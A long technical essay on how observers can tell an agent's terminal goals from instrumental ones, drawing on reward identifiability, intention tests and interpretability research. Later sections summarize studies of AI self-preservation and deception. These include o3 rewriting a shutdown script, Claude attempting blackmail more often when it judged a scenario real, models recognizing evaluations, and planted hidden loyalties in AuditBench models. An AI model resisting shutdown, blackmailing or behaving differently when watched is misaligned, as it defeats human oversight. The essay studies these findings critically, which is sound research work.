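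With 3 states and 2 actions in each, the reward consists of 6 numbers, but the policy gives only one independent probability per state, or 3 in all. That leaves 3 numbers free, which are the values of the 3 states. Cao and colleagues describe the basic challenge as separating immediate rewards from future ones, which is the problem of telling ends from means.

Their solution is to observe a second policy for the same reward, under different rules or a different discount rate. Suppose two rewards both fit both policies. The difference between them must then be a shaping term in each environment. If w and w′ are the two potentials, γ and γ′ the discount rates, and E and E′ the averages over next states, then for every state and action

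w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w′(s) − γ′E′[w′(s′)].

The environments are *value-distinguishing* if this can hold only when w or w′ is constant. The two rewards then differ only by a constant. There is one equation for each state-action pair but only two unknowns per state, so environments whose actions have varied enough effects usually meet this condition.

Changing the discount rate can help distinguish means from ends because it affects them differently. Someone who cared nothing about the future would pan for gold only if they enjoyed panning or gold itself. But it is hard to find two people who have the same terminal goal and differ only in patience, and observers who assume they have found such a pair may mistake a difference in goals for a difference in patience. Changing the rules seems more realistic, though it works only if the agent's reward stays the same and the agent understands the new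 rules.

### How much ambiguity matters

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe all the rewards that fit each kind of data, rather than adding assumptions until only one fits. They then ask whether the differences between those rewards matter for what the observer wants to do.

If an optimal agent takes every optimal action with some probability, a very large set of rewards fits its policy. We can choose any value function, set the rewards so that the agent's actions exactly achieve it, and make every other action fall short by as much as we like. All these rewards have the same optimal policies, so the differences between them don't matter for copying the agent in the same environment, but they do matter for predicting what it will do after the environment changes.

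How much we can infer about an agent's rewards also depends on the data. Skalse and colleagues show that if we see only where an optimal agent goes, its rewards in places it never visits are almost unconstrained. The main restriction is that they can't have made going there worthwhile. A complete policy is more informative than the neighbor's diary because it also specifies what the agent would do in those places.

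If the reward can depend on where an action leads, even the complete policy may not be enough to determine the action's average reward once the odds of its outcomes change. Suppose a mountain crossing ends in sun or snow with equal probability. A prospector who values sun at 1 and snow at −1 gets an average of 0, and so does one who values them at 1,000 and −1,000, so both cross equally readily. If the chance of sun rises to 51 percent, the averages become 0.02 and 20. Skalse and colleagues prove that an observer who has seen only the original environment can't rule out any average reward at all for an action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

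If a reward can depend on where the agent ends up, changing the environment's routes can't distinguish two rewards that differ only by shaping bonuses. The bonuses cancel over a history in any environment, as long as the discount rate stays the same. When Cao and colleagues recover the reward from two environments, they assume that it depends only on the state and action, which rules out bonuses that depend on where the agent ends up. Whether a second environment can identify the reward therefore depends partly on which kinds of reward the observer considers.

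Some environments also reveal much more about an agent's reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same features and different layouts. A reward learned in one grid works in both, but one learned in the other can fail when the layout changes, even with unlimited data. An observer may not need to identify the reward fully, though. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2022 result guarantees that a learned reward will carry over to new environments if the ones already observed have sufficiently different transition probabilities.

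### The ideal agent

These theorems concern which rewards fit a policy, but gold can score higher than the terminal goal even when the complete policy isn't quite optimal for gold. As we saw earlier, this problem should go away for an ideal agent, one that no computable policy can match on T, because the agent's g(T) is infinite and its g(I) is finite. We still need to check that g(I) is finite for every goal I that the agent doesn't serve optimally.

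Suppose the agent falls short of the best possible result for I by some amount δ. A program can compute I to any accuracy from a finite part of a history, so after some number of steps n, nothing can change I by as much as δ. Now consider a policy that uses a table to copy what a best policy for I does in the first n steps, and then does anything afterward. This policy falls short of the best result by less than δ, so it serves I better than the agent does. With finitely many actions and observations, the table is finite, so some program of finite length L can produce it. Under a Solomonoff policy prior, g(I) is therefore at most about L.

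So the argument works, but a finite number of bits can still be enormous. For the prospector, who has four options a day in good or bad weather, a table covering ten days takes 4,092 bits, and one covering thirty days takes over 4 billion. The less of I the agent sacrifices, the more days the table may need to cover, though a well-designed program could be far shorter than the table.

The result does have implications for real agents. If a series of agents gets better and better at T, approaching an ideal that no program reaches, their g(T) grows without limit. If every ideal agent for T would have to sacrifice some of I, the g(I) of the agents in the series stays bounded, so g(T) eventually exceeds g(I). But we don't know how capable an agent has to be for this to happen. If K ignores running time, short programs that run for extremely long times can also make g(T) grow very slowly.

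The argument also requires an agent that would give up some of I for T. The weaver took all the wool, which is optimal for "wool ever gathered". If the wool had been so hard to get that no computable policy could match the weaver, both goals would have infinite scores, and subtracting the goals' lengths couldn't separate them.

A broad prior over environments, such as the Solomonoff prior, helps distinguish the two goals because it gives some probability to worlds where a stranger offers a finished band to anyone who leaves the wool behind. An ideal band-lover would accept a credible offer, while an ideal wool-gatherer would refuse. If the weaver might encounter such an offer, a policy of accepting it is evidence against wool as the terminal goal, even if no stranger ever appears.

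### Kosoy's uniqueness conjecture

Ruling out one rival at a time doesn't show that only one goal fits. In 2020 Kosoy proposed a weaker claim that would often be enough. If a policy looks highly intelligent under each of two goals, then optimizing either goal, with the beliefs that go with it, should serve the other almost as well. A critic objected that this doesn't tell us which goal the agent has. Kosoy replied that we needn't identify the goal, since producing behavior that serves it may be enough. She thought her formal statement of the claim was probably false, but that another version might hold.

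Her 2023 conjecture is that if the same policy is AIXI, the ideal agent under a Solomonoff prior, for two computable utility functions, then the two functions must be *locally equivalent*. This means that for any history, one function equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, across all histories that share a long enough beginning with it. Full equivalence seemed too strong, because small changes in reward that happen only a few times might never affect a decision.

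One reader wondered whether even this was too strong, since squaring a positive utility function leaves its highest point in the same place. Kosoy answered that squaring changes the expected utility of gambles. If the farm is worth 1, the claim 0.5 and the camp 0, an even gamble between the farm and the camp is as good as the claim. Squaring lowers the claim to 0.25 but leaves the gamble at 0.5, so the gamble becomes better.

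The reader's other question raised a stronger objection, that a Go program's strategy probably wouldn't change if it valued some bizarre position at −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated is "obviously false". If the ideal agent never chooses some action, we can change the utility of everything that could follow that action to 0, the lowest possible value. The agent then has even more reason to avoid the action, so its policy is still optimal. But the new utility function is constant across those outcomes, and the old one may not have been.

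For example, a prospector who never enters the rotten shaft may think some of the things that could happen inside are much worse than others, but we can't tell which ones from the decision to stay out.

Kosoy suggested several repairs. The utility function could depend only on observations, not actions, or be restricted to a class of reward functions she had defined in earlier work. Another option is to compare the two functions only along histories the policy could produce, though this may be too weak for her purpose of building an AI system that pursues a person's goals better than the person can. The policy could also be required to be optimal even after actions it would never take. This would make the prospector's behavior inside the shaft informative, but she didn't see how to extend the requirement to imperfect agents.

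The other counterexample is the earlier policy that always takes the same action and is optimal for two very different functions. That policy is too simple to be perfectly goal-directed. The commenter who constructed it suspected that similar cases exist among uncomputable policies, but couldn't find one. So it remains open whether some version of the conjecture holds for perfectly goal-directed agents. If one does, an ideal agent's policy would nearly determine its terminal goal, and we could not mistake gold for the farm as that goal. We would still need a separate argument for agents with finite scores.

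### Whether there is always a fact to find

So far we have assumed that the agent has a definite terminal goal. John Stuart Mill gave a reason to doubt this in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that people first want money for what it can buy, and often come to want it for itself. The desire to have money can then become stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires for what it can buy fade.

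In our model, a prospector like this starts with x at 0, and x rises over the years. An observer could still find out how much of the farm the prospector would give up for gold at each age. But that amount changes, so the question of whether gold is "really" a means or an end may have no simple answer. The young prospector might also sign a contract to prevent the old one from hoarding, and the old one might try to break it. No single utility function, except a contrived one, makes both choices optimal.

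Rajcic and Søgaard go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because any such measure describes only how well a system fits the model that someone has chosen for it. One of their arguments is that we can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and they see no general way to decide where to stop. For example, a mouse running toward a piece of cheese might want that piece or any cheese, and might want to eat it now or keep it for later.

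A complete policy settles many of these questions because it specifies what the mouse would do if we replaced the cheese or locked it up until tomorrow. If two descriptions predict the same behavior in every possible history, the choice between them may matter as little as the choice between dollars and cents. But the difference can also be substantive, because one policy can be optimal for two goals that differ about outcomes the agent always avoids, as in the case of the rotten shaft.

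Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger case about the model itself. In another of their examples, every path leads the mouse into a black hole. Whether its wandering counts as successful pursuit of the black hole depends on how we set up the problem. S(U) has a similar weakness because it depends on the observer's choice of states, priors and programming language.

Kosoy accepts some of this. She doesn't think that treating people as agents with well-defined goals describes them perfectly, and compares it to speaking of the sun's center of mass. Nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers use its center of mass without difficulty. She expects different languages to agree about the goals of highly agentic policies. That is a mathematical claim and could turn out to be false, but Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, mostly a mouse or a stone on a grid, don't refute it. Rajcic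 and Søgaard also allow that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings.

Looking inside the agent may not settle which goal it has either. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. This progress signal is more like a value function than a reward. If some agents store only such a signal, many different goals could have produced what an observer finds.

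In Kosoy's alignment protocol, an agent's "policy" can include some of its internal computations as well as its outward behavior. She speculates that part of a person's inner mental life would count as inputs and outputs. If so, the prospector's private thoughts about the photograph would be part of the policy, and could help identify the farm as the goal even if the prospector never told anyone about them.

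## Testing which goal is terminal

The neighbor can't observe the prospector's complete policy, but can sometimes arrange the most revealing situations. In the valley, anything that got the prospector more gold also helped the prospector get the farm. A useful test breaks this connection, so that someone who wants gold and someone who wants the farm have reasons to act differently.

### Intended outcomes and side effects

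Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, explain what such a test measures. Roughly, an agent *intends* an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would want it as much as before if something else were sure to destroy the car. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

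The formal version uses a causal graph that runs from the agent's decision, through the events it affects, to the agent's utility. An agent with policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it],

and no smaller set would do. The requirement that the set be as small as possible keeps out side effects.

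Suppose the farm is worth 100 to the prospector and the effort of panning subtracts 10, so panning yields 90. The alternative is to rest, and to buy the farm if enough gold turns up anyway. Resting normally yields 0. If the gold were guaranteed, resting would yield 100, which is more than 90, so the prospector intends to get the gold. Resting would also yield 100 if the farm were guaranteed, so the prospector intends to get the farm too. Guaranteeing a sore back wouldn't make resting any better, so the sore back is a side effect.

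Gold passes this test even though the prospector wants it only as a means. Ward and colleagues want their definition of intention to include means. Under it, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and stay switched on, because it would skip any of these steps if that step were sure to happen anyway. The definition therefore separates goals from side effects, but it doesn't identify which goals are terminal.

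We can test whether the prospector wants gold for itself or only to buy the farm by guaranteeing the farm and checking whether the prospector still wants gold. If gold mattered only because it buys the farm, the prospector no longer has a reason to want it. Someone who values the gold at 100 and the farm at nothing keeps panning, because panning still yields 90 and resting yields 0.

Ward and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this version, the agent still ran to the end of the level. So getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behavior. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route to get the coin.

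### Pulling the means and the end apart

The easiest test to arrange is to supply the means for free. Suppose the neighbor gives the prospector enough gold to buy and restore the farm. A prospector who wants the farm will stop panning and buy it, while one who wants gold will keep the gift, and will go on panning if more gold is always better. Stopping doesn't by itself show which goal is terminal, because someone who wanted only that much gold would stop too. The prospector's next action is more informative. The neighbor can run this test without knowing about the farm, and might learn about it from the result.

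Ward and colleagues tried something similar with the language model GPT-4. They instructed it to make a user say "banana" and told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user had said "monkey", it stopped trying to elicit that word and steered the conversation toward "banana". Because the instructions stated the terminal goal, this is more a check of the method than a discovery about GPT-4.

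An observer who has some idea of what the means is for can instead stop it from serving that end. If the farm and the photograph both burn, only a prospector who likes gold for its own sake keeps panning, just as when someone else bought the farm in the earlier model.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid toward a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key, which it did in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. In another grid, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 percent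 of runs.

These results fit a model that usually treats the key as a means but also has some attraction to keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the attraction may come from associations in its training data, such as the role of keys in games. The attraction seems too weak to call the key a terminal goal, since a model with that goal would presumably have fetched far more than 17 percent of the keys.

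*Instrumental Choices* (2026) compares matched versions of tasks in seven scenarios on a computer terminal. The models' behavior was sensitive to whether an action was useful for the task, as we would expect if the action was a means to an end. But the benchmark records only behavior, and causes other than usefulness may also fit the results.

A more demanding test is to offer the end in exchange for the means. The neighbor offers the farm, fully restored, for all the prospector's gold and a promise never to pan again. A prospector who wants only the farm accepts, one who wants only gold refuses, and one who wants both may do either, depending on how much they must give up. By varying that amount, the neighbor can measure how much the prospector values gold for its own sake, as with the earlier choice between the claim and a gamble on the farm.

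Sometimes an observer can wait for the last step, when the means has no further use. At that point value and reward are the same, so anything the agent valued only as a means is worth nothing. If the prospector has restored the farm, needs nothing else, and still stops to pick up a nugget on the last day of life, the prospector probably likes gold for its own sake.

Finally, an observer can see which version of the means the agent chooses. The neighbor might offer ten ounces of gold in the valley or nine ounces in a bank near the farm. Someone who wants gold for its own sake takes the ten ounces, while someone who needs the gold at the farm may prefer nine, to avoid carrying ten over the mountains.

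| Test | Gold is only a means | Gold is the only end | Both gold and the farm are ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply enough gold for free | Goes to buy the farm | Keeps the gold and may pan for more | Buys the farm, then may return to panning |
| Make the farm unobtainable | Stops panning | Keeps panning | Keeps panning if gold alone is worth the effort |
| Offer the farm for all the gold | Accepts | Refuses | Depends on the price |
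| Watch when gold has no further use | Ignores it or gives it away | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Offer less gold in a more useful place | May take less gold | Takes more gold | Depends on the difference |

The table applies only if the farm is the only other thing the prospector wants. A prospector who also wants to support a sister may keep panning after the farm burns down. Continued panning therefore shows that the farm wasn't the only purpose of the gold, but not that the prospector wants gold for its own sake.

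### Why useful means hide their ends

The choice between ten ounces and nine is informative only because moving gold is costly. If the bank moved gold for free, the prospector would take the ten ounces and have them sent, whatever the gold was for. A resource is *fungible* to the extent that one unit can replace another, either because both serve the same uses or because they are easy to exchange. The more fungible the resource, the less we learn about an agent's terminal goal from which version it chooses.

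We can usually also learn something about an agent's end from the means it wants. Someone who buys a loom probably has a use for cloth. Convergent goals are the exception because they serve many different ends. Money is both convergent and fungible, and for both reasons it is hard to infer an agent's end from its pursuit of money.

Instrumental goals that many agents have in common also make up a large share of what an observer sees. Suppose 100 agents each have a different terminal goal, and all of them save money to achieve it. Saving money is only one of their 101 goals, but it accounts for 100 of the 200 cases in which an agent pursues a goal.

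An agent's pursuit of instrumental goals still gives some evidence about its terminal goal. If a means damages certain ends, an agent that pursues it probably doesn't have those ends. For example, if panning fills the stream with mud, we can be fairly sure that the prospector isn't there to protect the fish. The steps an agent takes toward a means may also be useful for something else it wants. A prospector who builds a cabin by hand, when a tent would do, may be practicing for a house. How the agent plans can also be a clue, since someone who turns down good offers for ten years probably has an end that can wait that long.

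These clues are weakest when the agent wants to hide its terminal goal. Someone with an objectionable plan for gold can work almost exactly like an honest prospector, because both need to get gold first, and their behavior may differ only when they spend it.

### How many choices the weaver needs

We can use the weaver example to estimate how much testing is enough. When the record stops after the gathering, T trails I by 65 bits. Suppose the weaver then faces yes-or-no choices that the pattern determines and that don't affect the amount of wool. Each choice adds one bit to g(T) and none to g(I). K(T) stays the same because the description of T already contains the pattern. After 65 such choices the two goals are tied, and the 66th puts T ahead.

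Weaving the band provides only 60 of these choices, so T was still 5 bits behind in the original example. The observer could get the other six by showing the weaver six pairs of ribbons, each with one ribbon cut from the right pattern, and seeing which ribbon the weaver keeps from each pair. This assumes that T covers the ribbons as well as the band. A choice among more options provides more bits. Picking the matching band out of 1,024 provides 10 bits, so seven such picks would be enough without any weaving.

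A trade works differently, because it counts against the rival goal. Earlier, the stranger offered a finished band, in the right pattern, to anyone who leaves all the wool behind. Suppose this offer comes before the walk and the weaver would accept it. We give equal weight to the situations with and without the offer, and now define T as ending up with the band by either route, still at 75 bits.

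A random policy matches the weaver on T only if it accepts the offer in one situation and gets all 100 choices right in the other, so g(T) is 101 bits, only one more than before. But the weaver now gathers 40 skeins in one situation and none in the other, an average of 20, which is about what a policy averages if it refuses the offer and tosses a coin at each farm. Over a quarter of random policies do at least as well as the weaver, so g(I) falls from 40 bits to about 1.9.

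| What the observer knows | S(T), the band | S(I), the wool |
|---|---|---|
| The gathering | −35 | 30 |
| The gathering and the weaving | 25 | 30 |
| Both, and that the weaver would accept the trade | 26 | −8 |

To count against both "wool held at the end" and "wool ever gathered", the offer has to come before the weaver gathers the wool. A trade after the walk would count against only the first.

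An observer who favors the wool goal could also add an exception, such as "gather wool, unless someone offers a band". This amended goal accounts for 41 bits of success, so it beats the band goal again if the exception takes fewer than 5 bits to state. The test can counter this by also offering bands in other patterns. If the weaver refuses those and accepts only the right one, the exception has to specify the pattern, which takes about as many bits as it does in T.

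These tests don't help rule out the contrived goal of doing exactly what the weaver does. Under a uniform policy prior, that goal gains about as much from each choice as T does.

### How the tests fail

The weaver may doubt the stranger. Suppose a prospector who wants only the farm has an 80 percent chance of getting it by continuing to pan, and would lose everything by accepting the neighbor's offer if it were a swindle. Accepting makes sense only if the offer is more than 80 percent likely to be honest. So a prospector who refuses may distrust the neighbor rather than value gold for its own sake.

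Accepting the offer is stronger evidence of the agent's terminal goal than refusing it. Suppose farm-seekers refuse 60 percent of the time because they are suspicious, while gold-lovers refuse 95 percent of the time. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the agent is a gold-lover rather than a farm-seeker by only about 1.6. An acceptance multiplies the odds that it is a farm-seeker by 8, since 40 percent of farm-seekers accept and only 5 percent of gold-lovers do.

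An agent may also keep a reserve. The prospector might hold back some gold after buying the farm in case the roof leaks, and the weaver might keep some wool for repairs. A reserve adds to the success of "wool held at the end", as in the earlier spending example, but it may reflect caution rather than hoarding. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to remove the reserve's future uses, for example by insuring the roof, and the agent would have to trust the insurance.

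Mixed goals are harder to test one at a time. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would be enough on its own. If only the tax deduction were guaranteed, she might still give, and an observer could wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about it. Their definition therefore lets the observer guarantee several outcomes together. With many possible reasons, there are soon too many combinations to test.

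Ward and colleagues also prove when an observer can infer intentions from changes in behavior alone. The agent must choose the best policy under every intervention, and it must keep its original policy only if that is strictly better than the alternative. Habit violates the second condition. A prospector who has panned every morning for ten years may keep panning for a while after the farm burns down because nothing else seems better.

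The observer and the agent must also understand the intervention in the same way. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user had the knowledge. But GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

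Experiments on shutdown have a similar problem. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests in which Palisade Research gave language models a series of math problems and warned them of a coming shutdown. OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. The large effect of one sentence fits a criticism by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, cited in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), that such resistance may come from conflicting instructions.

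Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. A permanent shutdown ends the model's survival and also removes any chance of finishing the problems later, so this result doesn't show that the models value survival for its own sake. A better test would let another system finish the problems, so that only the model's own survival was at stake. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about two other studies of self-preservation. Both used artificial crises that made the agent's goal very prominent, so they can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler responses to the scenario.

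An agent may behave differently when it expects a test. Chin describes an Anthropic experiment in which the language model Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the scenario as real in its reasoning. A prospector who knows that the neighbor distrusts gold-lovers could pass a test by giving away a little gold. Larger and irreversible trades are harder to fake, because a gold-lover who gives up all the gold has lost what the deception was meant to protect.

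### Altman's protocol for survival

Because behavior can mislead, a test for terminal goals might look for a signal behind it. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) proposes the Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol, which is meant to determine whether an agent values survival as an end or as a means. Type A agents maximize the expected number of future steps in which they are alive, with later steps counting for less. Type B agents maximize a task reward and stay alive only because it helps them earn that reward.

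The experiment places both types of agent in a 10×10 grid with a goal cell and a shutdown trap. Each run lasts 100 steps, and the protocol records seven features at each step: two coordinates, the action, the reward, a safety signal, how close the agent is to the goal, and whether it is alive. These features train a Quantum Boltzmann Machine, a statistical model that runs on an ordinary computer but uses mathematics from quantum physics. Its eight hidden units form a compressed description of the run.

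The protocol splits the hidden units into two halves and computes the von Neumann entropy of one half,

S = −Tr(ρ log ρ),

where ρ is a matrix that describes the state of that half. Altman's hypothesis is that survival as an end is bound up with the rest of an agent's behavior, so it should produce stronger links between the two halves and a higher entropy. To classify a run as Type A, the protocol requires an entropy above about 1.97 and also sets minimum values for three other measures. Two filters reject agents that merely move in cycles.

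| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Type A and Type B, 30 runs each | Entropy gap of 0.381, 100% accuracy |
| Same comparison with a classical Boltzmann machine | Gap of −0.083, 50% accuracy |
| Same comparison with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data | Gap of 0.001, 71.7% accuracy |
| Control agents with high-entropy behavior | 40% false positives |
| Control agents designed as mimics | 40–75% false positives |
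| One-dimensional corridor, without retraining | Gap of −0.035 |

The 100 percent accuracy comes from the first phase of the experiments. The false positives and the failed transfer to the corridor suggest that the entropy reflects features of this particular grid and these agents. In a separate series, the gap also shrinks from 0.863 to 0.0025 as the grid grows from 10×10 to 50×50, and a rerun of the main comparison under nominally the same settings gave 0.577 instead of 0.381. Altman reports these problems and doesn't consider the protocol ready for use outside such experiments.

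Altman's best evidence for a graded signal comes from agents that mix the two goals. The average entropy rises with the weight on survival (correlation 0.934), though individual runs vary more than the averages do. The averages stay below 0.87, so even agents whose only goal is survival fall far short of the 1.97 threshold.

The baselines' failure is less clear than it appears. Altman reports an AUC of 0.000 for the classical Boltzmann machine. The AUC is the probability that a random Type A run scores higher than a random Type B run, so a useless measure would give 0.5. An AUC of 0 means that every Type A run scored lower than every Type B run. The classical model therefore separated the two types perfectly, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. In another comparison, Altman measured entropy for the quantum model and average activations for the others, so we can't tell whether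 the model or the measure made the difference.

The entropy also can't measure how strongly the two halves of the hidden units are linked, though that link was the reason for expecting Type A agents to have more entropy. Each term in the energy function, as Altman writes it, involves only one hidden unit, so the hidden units are independent for a given input. The entropy of half of them is therefore the sum of their separate entropies.

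### Whether an encoding can reveal more than behavior

The protocol computes its encoding from the record of each run, so the encoding can't contain information about the agent's goal that the record lacks, although Altman presents the protocol as a way to go beyond behavior to "latent structure". If Type A and Type B agents produced the same runs, their encodings would be the same and the gap would be 0. The perfect separation shows that the two types behaved differently in the grid.

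This isn't surprising, since the seven features include the reward and how close the agent is to the goal, and only Type B agents are trying to earn the reward. An encoding can still be useful if it brings out a difference that is hard to see in the raw record, but it can't distinguish two agents whose records are the same. To tell them apart, an experimenter could put a very large reward inside the shutdown trap. Only a Type B agent would go in if the reward were large enough.

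An agent's internal states could in principle contain evidence about its goal that no behavioral test would provide. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that a policy is a function of the agent's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. Someone who had the activations for every history could work out the policy, but two agents with the same policy might have different activations.

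Knowing what would count as such evidence is harder. Finding a representation of gold inside the prospector wouldn't show which goal is terminal, because a prospector who loves gold and one who wants it for a farm both have to think about gold. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues more generally that mechanistic methods depend on how we interpret internal states. To test whether the thought of gold depends on the thought of the farm, we would change the thought of the farm and see what happens to the thought of gold.

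### Reading goals from internal states

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model that writes computer code. Their prompts listed two to four subtasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose outputs represent the next subtask. Using these outputs, they could correctly describe the subtask over 90 percent of the time, three tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began it.

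Copying the outputs into a program in another language made the model carry out the same subtask there, with an average success rate of about 87 percent. So the representation specifies the subtask independently of the particular code that performs it.

They then had a larger set of 250 heads read from a different task description, while the rest of the model still read the original. About 94 percent of the time, the model switched to the subtask in the substituted description. They infer that the model repeatedly looks up its goal in the prompt and compares it with the work done so far, rather than carrying the goal from one word to the next.

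This is close to what we would want for the prospector, since it shows a current aim changing when the larger task changes. But the experimenters had written both the task and its steps into the prompt. We can't tell from the results where to look for a terminal goal that nobody wrote down, or whether the model would value any of the steps for their own sake.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from their grid-walking model's activations. It identified about 70 percent of the cells correctly and usually placed the goal square close to its true position. On average, about 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's detours, which could be mistaken for signs of a strange goal, came from false beliefs about the grid.

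The causal evidence is weaker. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, and the model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once. The model may not use the information in the form that the small network finds.

Other methods translate activations into ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how to turn Claude's activations into readable text. An observer could use these methods to ask why an agent wants gold. They might also help with agents that expect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an activation oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or real use.

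According to a commentary on Anthropic's work, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the decoded text indicated that Claude recognized an evaluation on 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. The commentary also warns that the decoded text can contain false claims. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies how an oracle can fail to report a particular concept that the activations contain. So if an oracle doesn't mention the farm, the prospector may still be thinking about it.

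Researchers can check these methods on models whose hidden tendencies they have created themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, that the models don't admit to when asked. They gave an automated investigator various tools for finding these behaviors. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, in effect testing its behavior in many situations.

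Internal evidence may be most useful for deciding which of those situations to try. For example, an observer might learn about the farm only from decoded text that mentions a farm and a photograph. The observer can then offer the farm in exchange for the gold and see whether the agent accepts, rather than relying on the decoded text alone.

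## Changing the score so that the terminal goal can win

Well-chosen tests give an observer better evidence, but the observer still needs a rule for weighing it. Under S(U), the wool outscored the band by 5 bits even though the observer saw the whole errand, so we might try changing the score. A good repair would put the band ahead without favoring a contrived utility function. Some of the repairs below come from published work, and we construct the others from the weaver's numbers.

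### Charging less for complexity

The simplest repair is to charge only c bits for each bit of description:

g(U) − cK(U).

The band then scores 100 − 75c and the wool scores 40 − 10c, so the band scores higher whenever c is below 12/13 (about 0.92). *Finding Goals in the World Model* already left this exchange rate open, but the threshold of 12/13 is specific to the weaver.

Any c below 1 lets a contrived utility function explain arbitrary behavior. Suppose someone makes 1,000 choices by tossing a coin. A function that rewards exactly those choices accounts for 1,000 bits of success and takes about 1,000 bits to describe. If c is 0.9, it scores about 100, and its score grows with every further toss. A simplicity prior over policies doesn't prevent this, because the contrived function still gets about K(π) bits of success, and the penalty for its description length is only 90 percent of that.

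A capable agent needs more irrelevant habits before this matters. When the wool was hard to get and the weaving was easy, the weaver's policy took 260 bits. With c at 0.9, the band scores 192.5, the wool 191 and the contrived function only 26. But each bit of irrelevant habit adds a tenth of a bit to the contrived function's score. The contrived function therefore overtakes the band once the weaver has about 1,700 bits of such habits, and most people probably have more than that.

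The repair also doesn't help an observer who has seen only the gathering. Both goals then account for 40 bits of success, so the shorter one wins at any positive c.

### Requiring near-optimal behavior

We could also consider only goals that the agent achieves almost perfectly, say to at least 95 percent of the best possible result. This doesn't exclude the goal of getting wool, because the weaver took every skein.

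A fixed threshold can even exclude the true goal. Suppose the weaver values each correct row and gets 56 of the 60 right, or 93 percent. The band then fails the test while the wool passes. Means are often easier to achieve than the ends they serve, so a slightly clumsy agent may look more committed to the means. Arghal and colleagues told their language model its goal, but found that its moves still became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more crowded with obstacles. A fixed threshold could therefore accept the correct goal in an easy grid and reject it in a hard one.

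The contrived function and "nothing matters" always pass the near-optimality test, so the observer still needs a penalty for length and some measure of how impressive the success is. The test is more useful in situations where the means and the end conflict, such as the stranger's offer of a finished band.

### Scoring many environments

We can extend S(U) to several environments by treating them as one long problem. Suppose the weaver visits 100 valleys with 40 skeins in each. In 99 of them, the weaver gathers all the wool, and the observer leaves before the weaving starts. In the last valley, the stranger offers the finished band, and the weaver accepts it and takes no wool. In a policy drawn from the uniform prior, every choice in every valley is an independent coin toss.

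| Goal | g(U) | K(U) | S(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take as much wool as possible | 3,682 | 10 | 3,672 |
| Get the band | 3,961 | 75 | 3,886 |
| Take wool, unless someone offers a band | 3,961 | 15 | 3,946 |

The band outscores plain wool by 214 bits, even though the observer has never seen the weaver weave. A single refusal of 40 skeins lowers the wool goal's score by about 320 bits relative to a perfect record, because far more policies can match 3,960 skeins than 4,000. However, the wool goal can outscore the band again if the observer adds a 5-bit exception to it, as in the earlier test with one trade. More environments may therefore just lead the observer to describe the means in more detail, unless some of them also reveal the pattern.

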